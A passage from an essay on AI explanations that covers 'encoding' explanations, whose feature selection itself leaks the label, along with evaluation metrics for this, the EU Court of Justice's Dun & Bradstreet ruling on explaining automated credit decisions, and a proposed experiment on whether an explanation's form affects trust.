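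Sometimes an explanation conveys more than the words or numbers in it. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes a method for explaining a diagnosis of pneumonia or a cold. The method shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair colour otherwise. Neither feature is informative about the disease, but anyone who knows the method can make the diagnosis by checking which feature it shows.

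Puli and colleagues call this encoding. An explanation consists of a selection *v* of features and their values *a*. Let *E*ᵥ record whether the method selected exactly the features in *v*. The explanation is encoding if, with some probability above zero, it shows a selection and values for which

the label *Y* depends on *E*ᵥ, given that the features in *v* have the values *a*

An explanation method encodes if knowing that it chose certain features helps to predict the label even after one knows their values. A method that always shows the same features can't encode, because its choice gives no information about the label.

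Explanations that look reasonable can encode too, not only deliberately absurd ones like the method with height and hair colour. In another of their examples, a blood test for troponin shows whether a patient with chest pain has a heart problem. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is informative about the patient's risk of dying, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray is more informative. An explanation that shows only the relevant image hides the troponin result that made it relevant.

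Their artificial dataset has the same structure, and we can use it to calculate the effect. Suppose troponin, the heart scan and the X-ray are each abnormal with probability 1/2, independently of one another. The outcome is bad for 90 per cent of patients whose relevant image is abnormal and for 10 per cent of those whose relevant image is normal. A doctor who knows only that the heart scan is abnormal should put the probability of a bad outcome at 70 per cent, because the scan is irrelevant for half of all patients. But if an explanation shows the heart scan only when it is relevant, a doctor who knows this should say 90 per cent, and the extra 20 percentage points come from the choice of image.

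This can mislead evaluators. ROAR and a similar test called FRESH check whether the features left out of an explanation still predict the label. Here they don't, because the explanation shows the only image that matters, so both tests give it their best possible score. EVAL-X, which measures how well the displayed values alone predict the label, is more robust to encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if explanations may show only one feature, none can reach that score in this example, and the encoding explanation scores better than one that always shows troponin (an average surprise of 0.64 bits against 1). Their own measure, STRIPE-X, penalises the dependence between choice and label, and ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

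Encoding also occurs in explanations that nobody designed to encode. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a system trained to select informative features can signal its answer by selecting a single feature, if there are no fewer features than possible answers and the labels contain no noise. Puli and colleagues report a case in which a black background pixel predicted a handwritten digit with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also asked a language model to explain film reviews without encoding, and found that its explanations still encoded.

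Encoding shows that form matters in one sense, because two explanations can contain the same value and still give the reader different information. But a reader who knows how the method selects features can rule out more possibilities than one who doesn't, so for the reader who knows, the selection is part of the content.

Even the order of a list can carry content. Suppose the bank always writes the either-or conditions in alphabetical order. The first condition for the loan model is then "A or C", whereas under either of the other two pairings it would be "A or B". A recipient who knows the ordering rule can therefore identify the pairing from the first condition alone. Without the rule, that condition would leave two pairings possible. The earlier calculation assumed a random order for this reason. Before researchers attribute an effect to form, they have to check that the form isn't carrying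 additional content.

### What EU law requires

European Union law sets separate requirements for the content and form of an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain data about her, and its information suggested that her credit standing was very good.

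The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An expert appointed by the Austrian court said this should include the mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. Under the judgment, as published by the legal database BAILII, the company must instead explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

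The Court's position is incompatible with the view that only content matters, because a formula could have all the content that anyone might want. The Court's reason is that people can't effectively use their right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

But a clear form can't make up for wrong content. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company would have to explain any difference between the assessment it described and the one that led to the refusal. The explanation must also let people understand which of their data the system used. The Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used".

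The Court suggests that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could meet the requirement. The reversal message about A and C would tell the loan applicant this. It is short and useful, but it names only two of the four factors the model used, so on its own it might not satisfy the rest of the judgment. The pair form names all four in one sentence. The either-or form would probably also be acceptable for two pairs, but it is hard to see how 1,024 conditions could count as concise.

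Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides case by case. The applicant may therefore receive less content than the judge receives, as well as a simpler form.

### Whether form reduces to content for a limited reader

Someone who thinks that only content matters could accept everything so far by redefining an explanation's content as what it allows a particular reader to rule out in the time available. The pair form would then have more content than the either-or form for a reader who reads only one item, and the same content for a reader who reads everything, so form would have no effect apart from its effect on content.

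This view has merit because it explains why a diagram helps a trained reader but not an untrained one, and why the formats in the egg experiment might have worked equally well. It also makes the testable prediction that differences between forms should disappear once readers have drawn the same conclusions from them.

Content would then depend on the reader as well as the explanation. The same letter from the bank would have different content for different applicants, and even for the same applicant at different times. Evaluators would still need the original notion of content to say that the two loan forms describe the same decisions, and that both do so correctly. So it seems better to keep the word "content" for what an explanation rules out when correctly understood, and to say that form affects how much of that content a reader can use.

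The results of Skirzynski and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. If a score function made people trust a model more because the function looked simple, the added trust may not have come from anything they inferred about the model's decisions, in which case a measure of usable information about those decisions would miss the effect. A defender of the measure could reply that the appearance changed a different belief, such as how reliable the model is. But the score function gave people no reason for that belief, so it would be odd to count the change as part of the explanation's content.

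An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would take one model that can be written both as rules and as a score, and randomly assign each participant to one form. They would invent factor names so that participants couldn't rely on what they know about lending, list the items in random order, and omit score totals so that neither form contains extra information. Half the participants in each group would have a short time limit. The other half would have no time limit and would practice until they could predict every decision correctly and the two groups were equally fast. All participants would then decide when to follow the model, which would sometimes be wrong.

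If people made different predictions from the two forms under time pressure, but made the same predictions and relied on both forms equally after practice, limits on processing would be enough to explain the effect of form. If people who could predict every decision equally well still relied more on the score, usable information about the decisions couldn't explain the influence of form. To detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation with 80 per cent probability, the experiment would need nearly 400 practised participants for each form, more than five times as many as saw each format in the egg experiment.
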